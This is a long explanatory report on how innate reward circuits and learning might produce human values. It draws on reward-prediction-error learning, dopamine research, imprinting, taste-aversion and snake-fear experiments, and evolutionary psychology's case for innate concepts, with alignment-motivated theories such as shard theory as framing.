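# Does the human genome build reward circuits that produce human values? The evidence for and against

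## The question, and how brains learn from reward

Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have long asked where human values come from. How do people come to care about particular things for their own sake, and how much of the answer lies in the genome? Suppose a three-year-old girl's parents bring home a baby sister. A few years later, the girl minds when her sister cries and saves half a biscuit for her, and she would keep doing so even if nobody praised her. Her genes could not have contained a description of that sister, so her brain had to form its own idea of her from what the girl saw and heard. Yet something in the genome made a human child likely to care about a sibling, and unlikely to care in the same way about an object such as the cot.

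In 2022 Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set the puzzle out as a chain of four steps:

1. Evolution found the human genome.
2. The genome specifies the human brain.
3. The brain learns most of its values and knowledge over a lifetime.
4. People reliably come to care about certain kinds of real things, such as dogs.

So some process between the genome and the adult reliably makes people care about real things. Turner wanted to understand that process because it might suggest how to give an AI system goals that concern the real world. Turner claimed only that people's values are regular, not that most people's values are good. A critic would probably start with the third step, because psychologists who credit infants with innate concepts would dispute the word "most". The verb "specifies" in the second step is also a problem.

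### Values, drives and reward signals

This report distinguishes values, innate drives and reward signals, which people conflate in everyday speech. A value is a lasting disposition to care about something for its own sake, such as a sister's welfare. An innate drive is a motive, such as hunger, that comes from circuits that develop without learning. A reward signal is an event in the brain that strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. When the girl finds sugar in a cupboard, hunger is the drive, and the reward signal is whatever happens in her brain at the first taste that makes her more likely to open the cupboard again.

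*Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) notes that "goal", "value" and "reward" have different meanings across disciplines, and even across rival theories in one discipline. "Reward" alone covers pleasure, reinforcement and motivation, which *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* treats as connected but separable functions. Of these, reinforcement matters most for learning.

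*On the origin of the reward function* (2025) draws a further distinction, between ends and means. An end has worth in itself, while a means is useful only because it leads to an end. If the girl is gentle with her sister only because her parents then praise her, her sister's comfort is a means, and the puzzle is how it becomes an end.

### Learning from prediction errors

The standard account of reward learning starts from surprise. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, although it came just before the outcome every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and it shows that closeness in time is not enough for learning: the outcome has to differ from what the animal expected. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew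 Barto turned the idea into a rule that works from moment to moment, temporal-difference learning. Its core is one line:

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the total reward that the learner expects from the present situation onwards, with distant rewards counting for less. V(next) is the same estimate for the situation that follows. The reward that arrives at this step is r, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The result, d, is the prediction error: positive if things turn out better than expected, negative if worse. The learner then moves V(now) by some fraction of d, the learning rate. (V is an expectation of reward and nothing more. It is not a value in the sense of caring about something.)

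Suppose the nursery door creaks each morning, and then the baby appears and smiles. A smile counts as a reward of 1. Let g be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5. The creak comes at an unpredictable moment, so the expectation just before it stays at about zero, and nothing further follows the smile. On the second morning, the expectation at the creak is 0.5. The error at the creak is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the error at the smile is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the fourth morning, the baby is grumpy and does not smile.

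| Morning | V(creak) before | Error at the creak | Smile? | Error when the smile is due | V(creak) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | yes | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | yes | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | no | −0.88 | 0.44 |

Over the first three mornings, the prediction error moves back from the smile to the creak that precedes it. If the girl happened to be waiting by the door when she heard the creak, the error now strengthens her habit of waiting there. But one missing smile halves her expectation of a smile. Her brain treats the creak as a means to the smile, and if she valued a sister only in this way, she would stop valuing her as soon as the smiles stopped.

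The rule also takes r as given. It describes how expectations spread from rewards to whatever predicts them, but not why a smile should count as a reward at all. The most obvious role for the genome is to specify what counts as a reward. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) lists candidates for rewards and punishers that need no learning: a sweet taste when energy is low, a salty one when salt is low, touch, a soothing voice, a smile, pain, and a threatening face. Some entries are guesses, such as flowers, for which the reason is uncertain. The list does not include "my sister", and nearly all of its entries are things that a fairly simple circuit might detect from the senses.

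### What dopamine neurons contribute

Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the relevant neurons in the midbrain release it into the striatum and other regions. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many of these neurons in macaques behave much like d. They fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted a reward, kept to their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come, which matches the pattern of the four mornings. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share of recorded neurons that behave this way at 55 to 80%.

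Such a correlation could arise even if dopamine activity were only a by-product of learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's design to test whether the activity causes learning. They used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats at the moment of a fully predicted reward, when there should have been no prediction error, and the rats learned about the added cue anyway. Other groups found that briefly silencing the neurons mimics the effect of a reward that is worse than expected.

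Later findings do not all fit this simple picture. Dopamine neurons differ according to where they project, and the match with d is clearest on the path from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, in the striatum. Dopamine there also rises steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects. The classical rule does not predict this rise, but a small change to the rule can account for it. Dopamine also helps animals learn links between events when no reward is present, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either improve the framework substantially or abandon it.

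The arithmetic in the table uses a constant learning rate of 0.5, which cannot produce a result found in mice. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learn from each experience grows in proportion to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times further apart, the mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so the total learned over a fixed period doesn't depend on the number of pairings. The rival model works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that in this model dopamine conveys a causal association instead of a prediction error.

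The dispute between the two models has limited bearing on where values come from, since both describe how a brain learns from events that already count as rewards. The findings on learning without reward arguably matter more, because they suggest that the girl could form a detailed idea of her sister by prediction alone, before she cares about her.

### Where this happens in the brain

Five brain areas come up repeatedly in this dispute. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles detailed perception, language and planning, and presumably holds most of the girl's concept of her sister. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives much of the brain's dopamine, and helps select actions and thoughts. The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, links sights, sounds and smells to emotional reactions such as fear. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain,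 regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones, and plays a large part in sex, aggression and parenting. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. It contains the midbrain dopamine neurons and also quick, crude sensory circuits, including the superior colliculus, which responds to simple visual patterns.

### Learning from scratch, and the grounding problem

Researchers disagree about how much these areas can do before any experience. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and most of the amygdala, but that the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. A brain area learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only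 as the area learns.

This claim is narrower than the old idea that the mind is a blank slate. An area that learns from scratch has no innate content, but it can still have innate learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan, and periods in which it learns faster. What it learns also need not come from the surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge a good song but has no recipe for singing one. The bird could learn the song by trial and error, and observers would rightly call the song natural to the species.

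If the cortex learns from scratch, the girl's concept of her sister is a pattern of connections that formed during her own life, and it has no label. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares such knowledge to a huge store of entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". An innate circuit in the hypothalamus would somehow have to respond when the right entries become active. Here, "the symbol grounding problem" refers to this difficulty. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) used the term in an older sense, for the problem of how symbols in a formal system can have meaning at all. Harnad's answer was to build them up from sensory representations.

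As Byrnes points out in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised March 2025), it is not enough to say that the genome wires the right neurons to the right circuit, or that the brain learns the connection. The neurons' meaning depends on what the child has happened to learn, so we still need to explain how development could pick them out. Learning the connection requires a teaching signal, and something must produce it at the right moments, before the brain has learned which moments those are.

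### Three candidate answers

The genome might build concept-scanning circuits, which are innate circuits that recognise a learned concept in the brain's world model, such as "my sister is in danger", and respond with reward or emotion. Turner argued in 2022 that this is implausible for most concepts, because a learned concept has no predictable location in the brain.

Byrnes's answer relies on sensory proxies, which are simple cues, such as a cry or a face-like pattern, that an innate circuit can detect and that usually accompany what matters. The circuit's response trains a learned predictor with a fixed output line, called a trained detector, which later fires at the mere thought of the sister.

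Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, holds that a few crude rewards followed by general learning are enough to produce human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile triggering reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend, and this develops into a lasting influence on later decisions.

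The last two answers overlap, since a smile is a sensory proxy under both, but they differ over how much the genome supplies. Byrnes expects a fair number of specific social circuits, each able to train its own detectors. On the crude-reward view, the genome supplies only a short list of rewards, which feed one general learning process, and the social detail comes from experience.

They also lead to different expectations. Concept-scanning circuits would be more likely if children reacted strongly to an abstract situation, such as a betrayal, the first time they understood it, whatever their earlier experience and without a telltale sight or sound to trigger the reaction. A fixed connection from the relevant part of the cortex to an emotional circuit, in the same place in everybody, would be even stronger evidence for them.

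If simple cues train the detectors, a crude dummy with the right outline or sound should set off the innate reaction. A child who never encountered the cue while the detector was learning should lack the later response, however well she understood the concept. Damage to a small circuit below the cortex should also remove one kind of caring and leave the others intact.

If human values come mainly from crude rewards, what people care about should depend on their history of reward. Children whose early rewards came from different sources should develop noticeably different values, and losing a specific social circuit should have little effect on values as long as ordinary rewards and general learning remain intact.

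It is hard to tell from infants what is innate, because they start learning early. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has already had four million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb. Even when a newborn does something useful that it cannot have learned, researchers still have to determine whether the cortex or the brainstem produced it.

### What "innate" can mean

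The word "innate" makes this harder to discuss. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted six meanings: present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging through development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports that Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 definitions and found only eight of them reasonably sound. With so many meanings, people can show that a trait has one property and wrongly infer that it has another. For example, a researcher might find a behaviour at birth, call it innate, and conclude that upbringing cannot change it. Scientific training seems to offer little protection. In one small questionnaire study about birdsong, scientists were as ready as lay people to call a trait innate because of a single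 feature. Some philosophers would drop the word. But Mark Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, thinks one can sensibly ask what is innate without first settling what innateness is, much as one can ask what people know without a theory of knowledge.

The phrase "specified by the genome" is no safer, because strictly speaking genes code only for the order of amino acids in proteins, and everything else is a further consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which President Nixon ordered a cover-up that led to his downfall but did not order his downfall. The environment can also carry developmental information. In many reptiles, for example, the temperature of the egg determines the sex of the young. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose in *The Genomic Code* that the genome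 encodes a compressed generative model of the organism, which development unpacks. In this model, a limited set of hidden variables jointly shapes many traits. If they are right, we should not expect the genome to contain a separate entry for each trait, let alone for each value.

Under all three candidates, the genome specifies the girl's love for her sister in a loose sense, because it builds a brain that will probably come to love a sibling in a normal family. The candidates disagree about which circuits fit the last of Bateson's meanings, "not learned". The fact that people everywhere care about their families cannot settle that, because people everywhere can learn the same thing. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out in 1975 that everybody believes water quenches thirst. A few drinks are enough to teach that belief, so it is hard to see why anyone would need it at birth.

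## Instinct and its critics: imprinting, faces and snakes

Biologists argued over the word "innate" in the mid-twentieth century, and many of the best examples of sensory proxies still come from the animals they argued about. The dispute centred on Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who helped found ethology, the study of animal behaviour in its natural setting. In 1935 he published a long paper in German on how birds recognise their companions, followed by an English summary, *The Companion in the Bird's World* (Lorenz, 1937).

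### Lorenz's locks and keys

Lorenz kept tame jackdaws that flew free. If he gripped one in his hand, the others attacked him furiously. They once attacked him the same way when he was carrying a wet black bathing suit. He found that any living creature carrying something black, glistening and dangling provoked the attack, even another jackdaw with the wrong sort of nest material. Jackdaws can tell one another apart, but this reaction, which protects a companion, didn't depend on which companion was held or whether one was held at all.

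Lorenz compared such a reaction to a lock, and the small combination of stimuli that triggers it to a key. The animal inherits a readiness to respond to that combination. A tick, for instance, will try to bite anything that smells of butyric acid and is about 37°C. The key has to be simple but unlikely to turn up by accident. A bathing suit can trigger the jackdaw's reaction, but wild jackdaws rarely encounter one.

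Lorenz noticed that evolution has more freedom when an animal is reacting to its own species. Young blue tits can evolve bright yellow marks at the corners of the mouth while their parents evolve an urge to feed whatever displays them, whereas pike cannot evolve a mark on the minnows they eat. If Lorenz was right, social cues should be among the easiest things for an innate circuit to detect, because selection can shape the signal as well as the receiver. A baby's cry may be such a signal.

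A mallard mother with newly hatched ducklings will defend a Muscovy duckling from a human hand, because its distress call is much the same as a mallard duckling's. But she tolerates ducklings near her only if they have the right pattern of down. When the duckling she has just rescued tries to join her brood, she attacks it and may even kill it. Lorenz concluded that at this stage she has several separate reactions, each triggered by its own cue, rather than a single idea of "my duckling".

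### Imprinting

According to Lorenz, most birds do not recognise their own species by instinct. They learn what to follow, and later what to court, through a process he named imprinting. In 1936 he kept a greylag gosling away from other geese for over a week, until it followed people, and then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling used the hen for warmth and stayed near her for a fortnight, but it left her whenever Lorenz walked past. Once it needed less warmth, it waited around his front door for a person to come out.

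This is hard to explain if attachment comes from ordinary rewards, because the hen had supplied warmth and Lorenz only three walks of about a minute each. But this was only one gosling, and it had already spent a week with people.

Lorenz thought imprinting differed from associative learning in several ways. It happened only during a short period of life, which lasted a matter of hours in the partridge. It could determine the target of a behaviour long before the bird could perform it. For example, a Muscovy drake that had spent its first seven weeks with greylag geese tried to mate with geese ten months later. Imprinting also attached the bird to a kind of animal, not just to one individual, and it was irreversible.

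Imprinting has turned out to be less rigid than that. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes chicks that spent 15 or 60 minutes with either a red box or a blue cylinder and came to prefer it. A session with the other object the next day weakened the preference, although longer training made it more resistant. Lorenz's most famous goose, Martina, hatched in his house in 1935, imprinted on him and slept in his bedroom, but *My goose child Martina* (2011) records that she later mated with a gander.

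### Lehrman's critique

Lorenz wanted to treat behaviour the way zoologists treat bones, as something a species inherits. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this approach with evidence about how behaviour develops. One of his examples was pecking, which ethologists counted as innate because a newly hatched chick pecks without apparent practice. But the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos inside the egg and traced the peck to simpler movements. At first the heartbeat rocks the embryo's head. Later the embryo nods when something touches it, the beak begins to open with the nod, and fluid entering the beak makes the embryo swallow. By the time it hatches, the chick has been putting the parts of a peck together for days.

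Lehrman objected that the label "innate" adds nothing to an account like Kuo's and discourages people from looking for one. Internal and external influences interact in many ways during development, and no single pattern of interaction distinguishes the behaviour that evolution has shaped, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument.

This also undermined the ethologists' usual test, which was to rear an animal in isolation and see what it could still do. Isolation removes only the experiences the researcher has thought of. *How not to identify innate behaviors* points out that an experimenter who isolates a chick at hatching will miss anything it learned in the egg.

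Gilbert Gottlieb later found an example in newly hatched ducklings, which approach their mother's call even if they have never heard her. Blumberg (2016), in *Development evolving*, explains that the embryos call from inside the egg, and that the later attraction depends on how these calls shape their hearing. By changing what the embryos experienced, Gottlieb could make hatchlings of one species prefer the maternal call of another.

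Even gravity can play a part in how an instinct develops. April Ronca, Jeffrey Alberts and colleagues sent pregnant rats into orbit on the Space Shuttle and brought them back two days before they gave birth. Newborn rats normally flip over at once when released upside down in warm water. The shuttle pups often sank on their backs without trying to turn, but after a week on Earth they turned over normally.

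Ducklings still reliably develop an attraction to their mother's call, because every duck embryo hears duck embryos. Evolution can depend on that experience much as it depends on oxygen. Lehrman later wrote that natural selection favours genomes that guide development towards suitable results in a normal environment. He had argued that a behaviour's presence at hatching doesn't prove it was unlearned. That argument doesn't affect Lorenz's observations about keys, because a bathing suit provokes jackdaws however their reaction develops.

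The two camps met in Paris in 1954. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) describes a rivalry between Lorenz and T. C. Schneirla, Lehrman's doctoral supervisor. Schneirla thought that talk of innate instincts misdescribed development, while Lorenz thought nobody could understand the evolution of behaviour without the idea of innate instincts. They seem to have been asking partly different questions, Schneirla about how a behaviour forms and Lorenz about why it suits the animal's surroundings. Brigandt (2005) notes in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* that Lorenz never gave up his sharp division between the innate and the learned.

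### Taste, illness and shock

If experience shapes even the simplest instincts, the genome might still influence what an animal learns. The best-known evidence for this came from research on radiation. In the 1950s John Garcia noticed that rats drank less in a radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, and Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had learned to connect with feeling ill.

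Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats connect some cues with some consequences more readily than others. The rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. One group then received foot shocks, while the other became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium. When the researchers tested the cues separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste far more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

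The crossover matters because one cue would have come out ahead in both groups if saccharin were just easier to notice than a light, or illness just worse than a shock. Several journals still rejected the paper. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, Garcia (1981) recalled that some referees thought it had too many treatments and others too few.

However, Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the experiment had no control groups, so the rats might not have linked the cues with the consequences. A rat that has just been ill might be wary of any new taste, and one that has just had a shock might be wary of any new light or noise. Van Miller and Michael Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but fade quickly, within five minutes of a shock and within six hours of a lithium injection.

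Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment to exclude them. In a single trial, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received lithium, which causes illness, a shock or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day, the rats that had been ill received a shock and the shocked rats received lithium, so both groups had experienced both. On the sixth day, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before the shock, and the saccharin if it had come before the illness. They showed no sign of learning if the light had come before the illness or the saccharin before the shock.

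Adult rats could have learned this bias from ordinary life, in which food causes more stomach trouble than lighting does. George Gemberling and Domjan therefore repeated the experiment with one-day-old pups. Pups that young can't see or hear properly, so the researchers used a smooth cardboard floor instead of the light. Pups made ill avoided saccharin but not cardboard, while pups given shocks avoided cardboard but not saccharin. Experience in the womb might still have contributed, though it's hard to think what experience would do this.

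The update rule for reward learning could accommodate this result if the learning rate were high for taste followed by illness and close to zero for taste followed by shock. A genome could set such rates without encoding a concept of poison. Taste and sickness signals reach the brain along pathways that lie in much the same place in every rat, so development can connect specific pathways. The evidence is good, but there is less of it than its fame suggests. Domjan estimated in 2015 that fewer than a dozen studies had used the complete design.

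### Snakes and flowers

Snakes look like a harder case, because a snake is a kind of thing and not a simple sensation. Wild-reared rhesus monkeys fear snakes, but most laboratory-reared ones do not. In the 1980s Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues showed that laboratory-reared monkeys soon became intensely afraid of snakes after watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear flowers as readily as snakes. A live demonstration could not answer this, because monkeys learn more fear from watching a more frightened monkey, and they do not normally panic at flowers. The researchers therefore spliced videotapes so that the same display of fear appeared to be a reaction to a toy snake in one version and to silk flowers in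 another.

The researchers used 22 laboratory-reared monkeys. Each tape had 14 five-second scenes in which the model calmly reached past a wooden block for food, and six one-minute scenes in which it was terrified. The monkeys watched two tapes in each of 12 sessions, so each monkey saw 144 minutes of the terrified scenes. Before and after the sessions, the researchers put a treat behind a toy snake or some flowers and watched whether each monkey would reach across for it. The monkeys that had seen the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that had seen the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

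The monkeys could learn about flowers in other circumstances. When a picture of a snake or of flowers signalled food, they learned from either at about the same speed. They also needed far less than 144 minutes to become afraid of snakes. In later experiments, Mineka and Cook found significant fear after a single session.

So the laboratory monkeys had no ready-made fear of snakes, but they had a strong bias in what they could learn to fear. The bias also applied to rubber toys, which suggests that it depends on something like a long, sinuous shape and doesn't require knowing that snakes are alive or bite. John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Clark Barrett have used snakes to argue for much richer innate content, but such content isn't needed to explain these results.

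Psychologists disagree about where such a bias lies. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed an evolved fear module centred on the amygdala, which responds automatically to ancient threats and is hard to control by thinking. Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph objected in 2019 that researchers had been too quick to describe infants' reactions as fear. To call a reaction fear, they would want to see a negative emotion together with at least one other response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and a reaction that grows as the threat grows, according to Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*. Staring at a snake would not be enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren't Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes a review of research on infants and toddlers which similarly concluded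 that children are not born with these fears but can learn them very quickly.

Perhaps evolution supplied only a tendency to look at snake-like shapes. An infant who looks at them longer has more chances to connect them with a frightened parent. The food experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea, because monkeys that paid more attention to snakes should also have learned faster about snakes and food. But fear might draw attention to snakes in a way that food does not, just as illness briefly makes rats wary of new tastes. On either account, the monkey responds innately to the shape but still has to learn to fear it.

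### Two systems in the chick

Chicks show more clearly how an innate preference and learning work together, because researchers can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis at Cambridge concluded that imprinting, which Lorenz had taken for one process, was two. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) reviews the experiments.

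Day-old chicks, still in darkness, spent two one-hour periods in running wheels. They then chose between a rotating red box and a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the farmyard hen. They showed no preference for the fowl two hours after the running wheels, but they did after 24 hours, although they had never seen a bird. Chicks that sat undisturbed in the incubator never developed the preference, so some mild stimulation was necessary, but it didn't have to include anything that looked like a hen.

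Other chicks spent time with either the box or the fowl before the test. This training shifted their choices towards the familiar object, as Lorenz would have expected. By the next day, the preference for the fowl had risen in every group, including the chicks trained with the box. The effect of training stayed the same size, so the two influences apparently just add together.

Johnson and Horn then tested chicks with altered versions of the fowl. The chicks were as drawn to a fowl with its head, wings, rump and legs in the wrong places as to an intact one. They preferred the intact fowl only when the alternative had no recognisable parts, such as a box covered with small scraps of the bird's skin. A head and neck attracted them as much as a whole fowl did, as did a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

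Chicks learn what their mother looks like through a different system, which depends on a small region of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, a chick can tell it from another stuffed jungle fowl, but not if surgeons removed the chick's IMM beforehand. The innate preference seems to use a different mechanism, since McCabe reports that a nerve poison that impairs imprinting leaves the attraction to the fowl intact. The attraction also does not limit what a chick can learn, since chicks that already preferred the fowl could still learn to recognise the red box.

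The learning system can attach a young bird to almost anything. *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* housed each newly hatched chick with seven red plastic balls, because a day of this produces a strong social attachment to the balls. In *Novel object recognition in the dorsomedial and ventral hippocampus*, the chick's companion was a red cylinder. Ducklings can even imprint on a relation between objects. After following a pair of objects with the same shape, they preferred a new matching pair to a new mismatched one, and ducklings that had started with a mismatched pair preferred mismatched pairs.

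No simple visual cue corresponds to "the same shape", so here an inborn tendency to approach has become attached to something fairly abstract that the duckling learned. Another experiment suggests how this happens. Researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second, and the chicks afterwards approached a light that flashed at the same rate. Presumably the circuits that control approach respond to the IMM's output because of where it arrives, regardless of what the stored pattern represents. Byrnes uses imprinting as a model for trained detectors.

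### Newborns and faces

The work on chicks prompted the discovery that newborn babies attend to face-like patterns. Johnson and John Morton later proposed, in 1991, that human face recognition also has two parts: Conspec, which directs a newborn's attention towards patterns that resemble a face, and Conlern, which learns about the faces the baby then sees.

Conspec could be very crude and still work. In an ordinary home, a baby who turns towards anything face-like will mostly end up looking at the people who look after it, and would have little chance to form an attachment to the wrong animal. But McCabe warns against naive comparisons between species as far apart as chicks and humans. A chick runs to the object it prefers and stays there, whereas a newborn only looks. A preference for looking at faces could help a girl to form a detailed idea of her sister, but it would not by itself make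 her care when her sister cries.

### What the mistakes reveal

Animals' mistakes are the best evidence of what their innate mechanisms detect. Successes are much less informative, because under natural conditions a simple cue and a full concept nearly always pick out the same thing. A circuit that recognised "my companion is in danger" would have no reason to respond to a bathing suit, especially in a bird that knows its companions individually, and one that recognised "mother" would not respond to a polecat.

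But some of Lorenz's birds responded to more than a simple cue. When he grasped a young raven that his tame male disliked, the male pecked the young bird. Later, when the male's mate became tangled in some knitting, he furiously attacked the servant girl who was trying to free her. His defence reaction evidently depended on who was in trouble, which a raven can only know by learning. Similarly, a mallard mother at first defends any duckling with the right call, but six or seven weeks later she recognises and defends her own young as individuals.

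Lorenz attributed the change to associative learning. The mallard could have learned to defend particular ducklings on sight by seeing them when she heard distress calls. A concept-scanning circuit would also explain the change and predict the delay, since a circuit cannot find a concept before it has formed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have a mallard raise ducklings that never make a distress call. She might well learn to recognise them by sight. If she normally learns from the calls which ducklings to defend, she should not defend these, but if an innate circuit searches for the concept of her own young, she should defend them anyway.

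## The case for innate concepts, 1987 to 2007

Lorenz had compared an innate reaction to a lock that a simple key can open. From the 1980s, a group of American researchers argued that the human mind has a great many such reactions, and that each needs at least the outline of a concept. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides set out the programme in *From Evolution to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1987) and called it evolutionary psychology.

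Cosmides and Tooby thought biologists had gone wrong by looking for human behaviour that evolution had fixed. Natural selection cannot act directly on behaviour, just as it cannot act directly on digestion. It shapes the teeth, enzymes and stomach that digest food. Similarly, it shapes mechanisms that take in information and produce behaviour, so two people with the same mechanisms will act differently if their circumstances differ. One of Cosmides and Tooby's examples was the newly hatched herring gull, which pecks at a red dot on its parent's beak, causing the parent to regurgitate food. They described both reactions as small programs that a silicon robot could run just as well.

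### The argument from value

Noam Chomsky had argued that children know more grammar than they could have learned from the speech they hear. Sceptics could always reply that the patterns of grammar are present in that speech, and that somebody may yet find a general learning method able to extract them. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, therefore looked for something that no learner could extract, because it is not in the input at all. They chose value, by which they meant the worth that a brain assigns to anything, including food and safety. This is broader than caring about something for its own sake. Their argument has four steps:

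1. The worth of a thing is not one of its observable properties. A human infant is something to care for, a meal, a home or an obstacle, depending on which animal meets it. The same man is a sexual partner to his wife and sexually repellent to his daughter.
2. General methods such as logic, association and induction can find only what is in the input, so they cannot discover what is good. This is a version of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".
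3. People and other animals do value things, and in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Some initial set of valuations must therefore be built in.
4. A valuation has to apply to something. A brain cannot prefer to be far from snakes unless it can tell snakes from other things. Some concepts must therefore be built in too.

Tooby and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that children pick up their values from other people. A child who watches somebody choose cannot see which options that person gave up, or how much they mattered. What is good for one person may also be bad for a rival. And children often resist what adults try to teach them. They refuse food that their parents urge on them, and many teenagers at religious schools ignore the school's views on sex. It seems right that a value everyone around a child discourages can hardly have come from those people, but the school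 example may show only that teenagers have an innate sex drive, which few people would dispute.

### One cue may be enough

Tooby and colleagues proposed that the fourth step needs only the least machinery that lets a motive find its proper objects, which they called minimal sufficient specification. The genome would then not have to contain a detailed idea of a snake or a rival. Adults have rich ideas of male and female, for example, but a developing sexual motive might in principle need only one innate cue that separates the two. Once the cue has sorted people into groups, the brain can learn what else the members of each group have in common. They expected such starting cues to look sparse and strange compared with the adult concept. But they thought attraction actually depends on many innate criteria, because with only one cue everyone of the same sex would be equally attractive.

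Their fullest example was a system for avoiding snakes. One part attaches an internal tag to anything that looks or moves like a snake. Another tracks the distance between the tagged thing and whatever needs protection, such as oneself or one's child. A third converts that distance into fear. Other systems must be able to weigh this fear against other motives, because a parent may have to approach a python to pull a child from its coils. Experience then adjusts the strength of the fear. A bite or another person's fear of a snake increases it, while a series of harmless encounters may reduce it.

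Tooby and colleagues thought that such a system probably makes closeness to a snake unpleasant in itself, so that distance is a goal in its own right. They doubted that it derives the need for distance from an imagined bite.

### How large the core must be

The first three steps are convincing, but people on every side of this dispute can accept them. Even someone who thinks the genome provides rewards only for sugar, warmth and touch accepts a built-in core of valuations. Tooby and colleagues acknowledged that the "real debate is over how large the core set must be".

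To estimate its size, the researchers asked whether the standards for success in two different parts of life could come from the same source. Food and friendship need separate standards, because a program that used kindness to choose food or flavour to choose friends would choose badly. Walking does not need its own motive, because people walk to get other things they want. The researchers listed eighteen areas they thought needed separate innate standards, including parenting, friendship, spiders and being watched, and said there were scores more.

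But the example of food and friends shows only that one standard cannot serve for both, not that friendship needs an innate standard of its own. A child who enjoys smiles, touch and comfort could learn that kind people provide them, and choose her friends accordingly. Tooby and colleagues sensibly proposed adding an innate element only if the existing ones, together with learning, could not produce the behaviour. They expected the minimum set of innate elements to be surprisingly large. Their list is best read as a set of candidates for this test.

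Learning can greatly extend a short list of innate rewards. The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2026), in *Innateness in Mind*, argues that mammals have many separate innate systems of motivation, for needs such as food, warmth, safety and the care of young. In his account, each system has a few built-in rewards or punishers, and through it mammals can learn to value new things for their own sake. For instance, children who eat broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter come to enjoy it plain.

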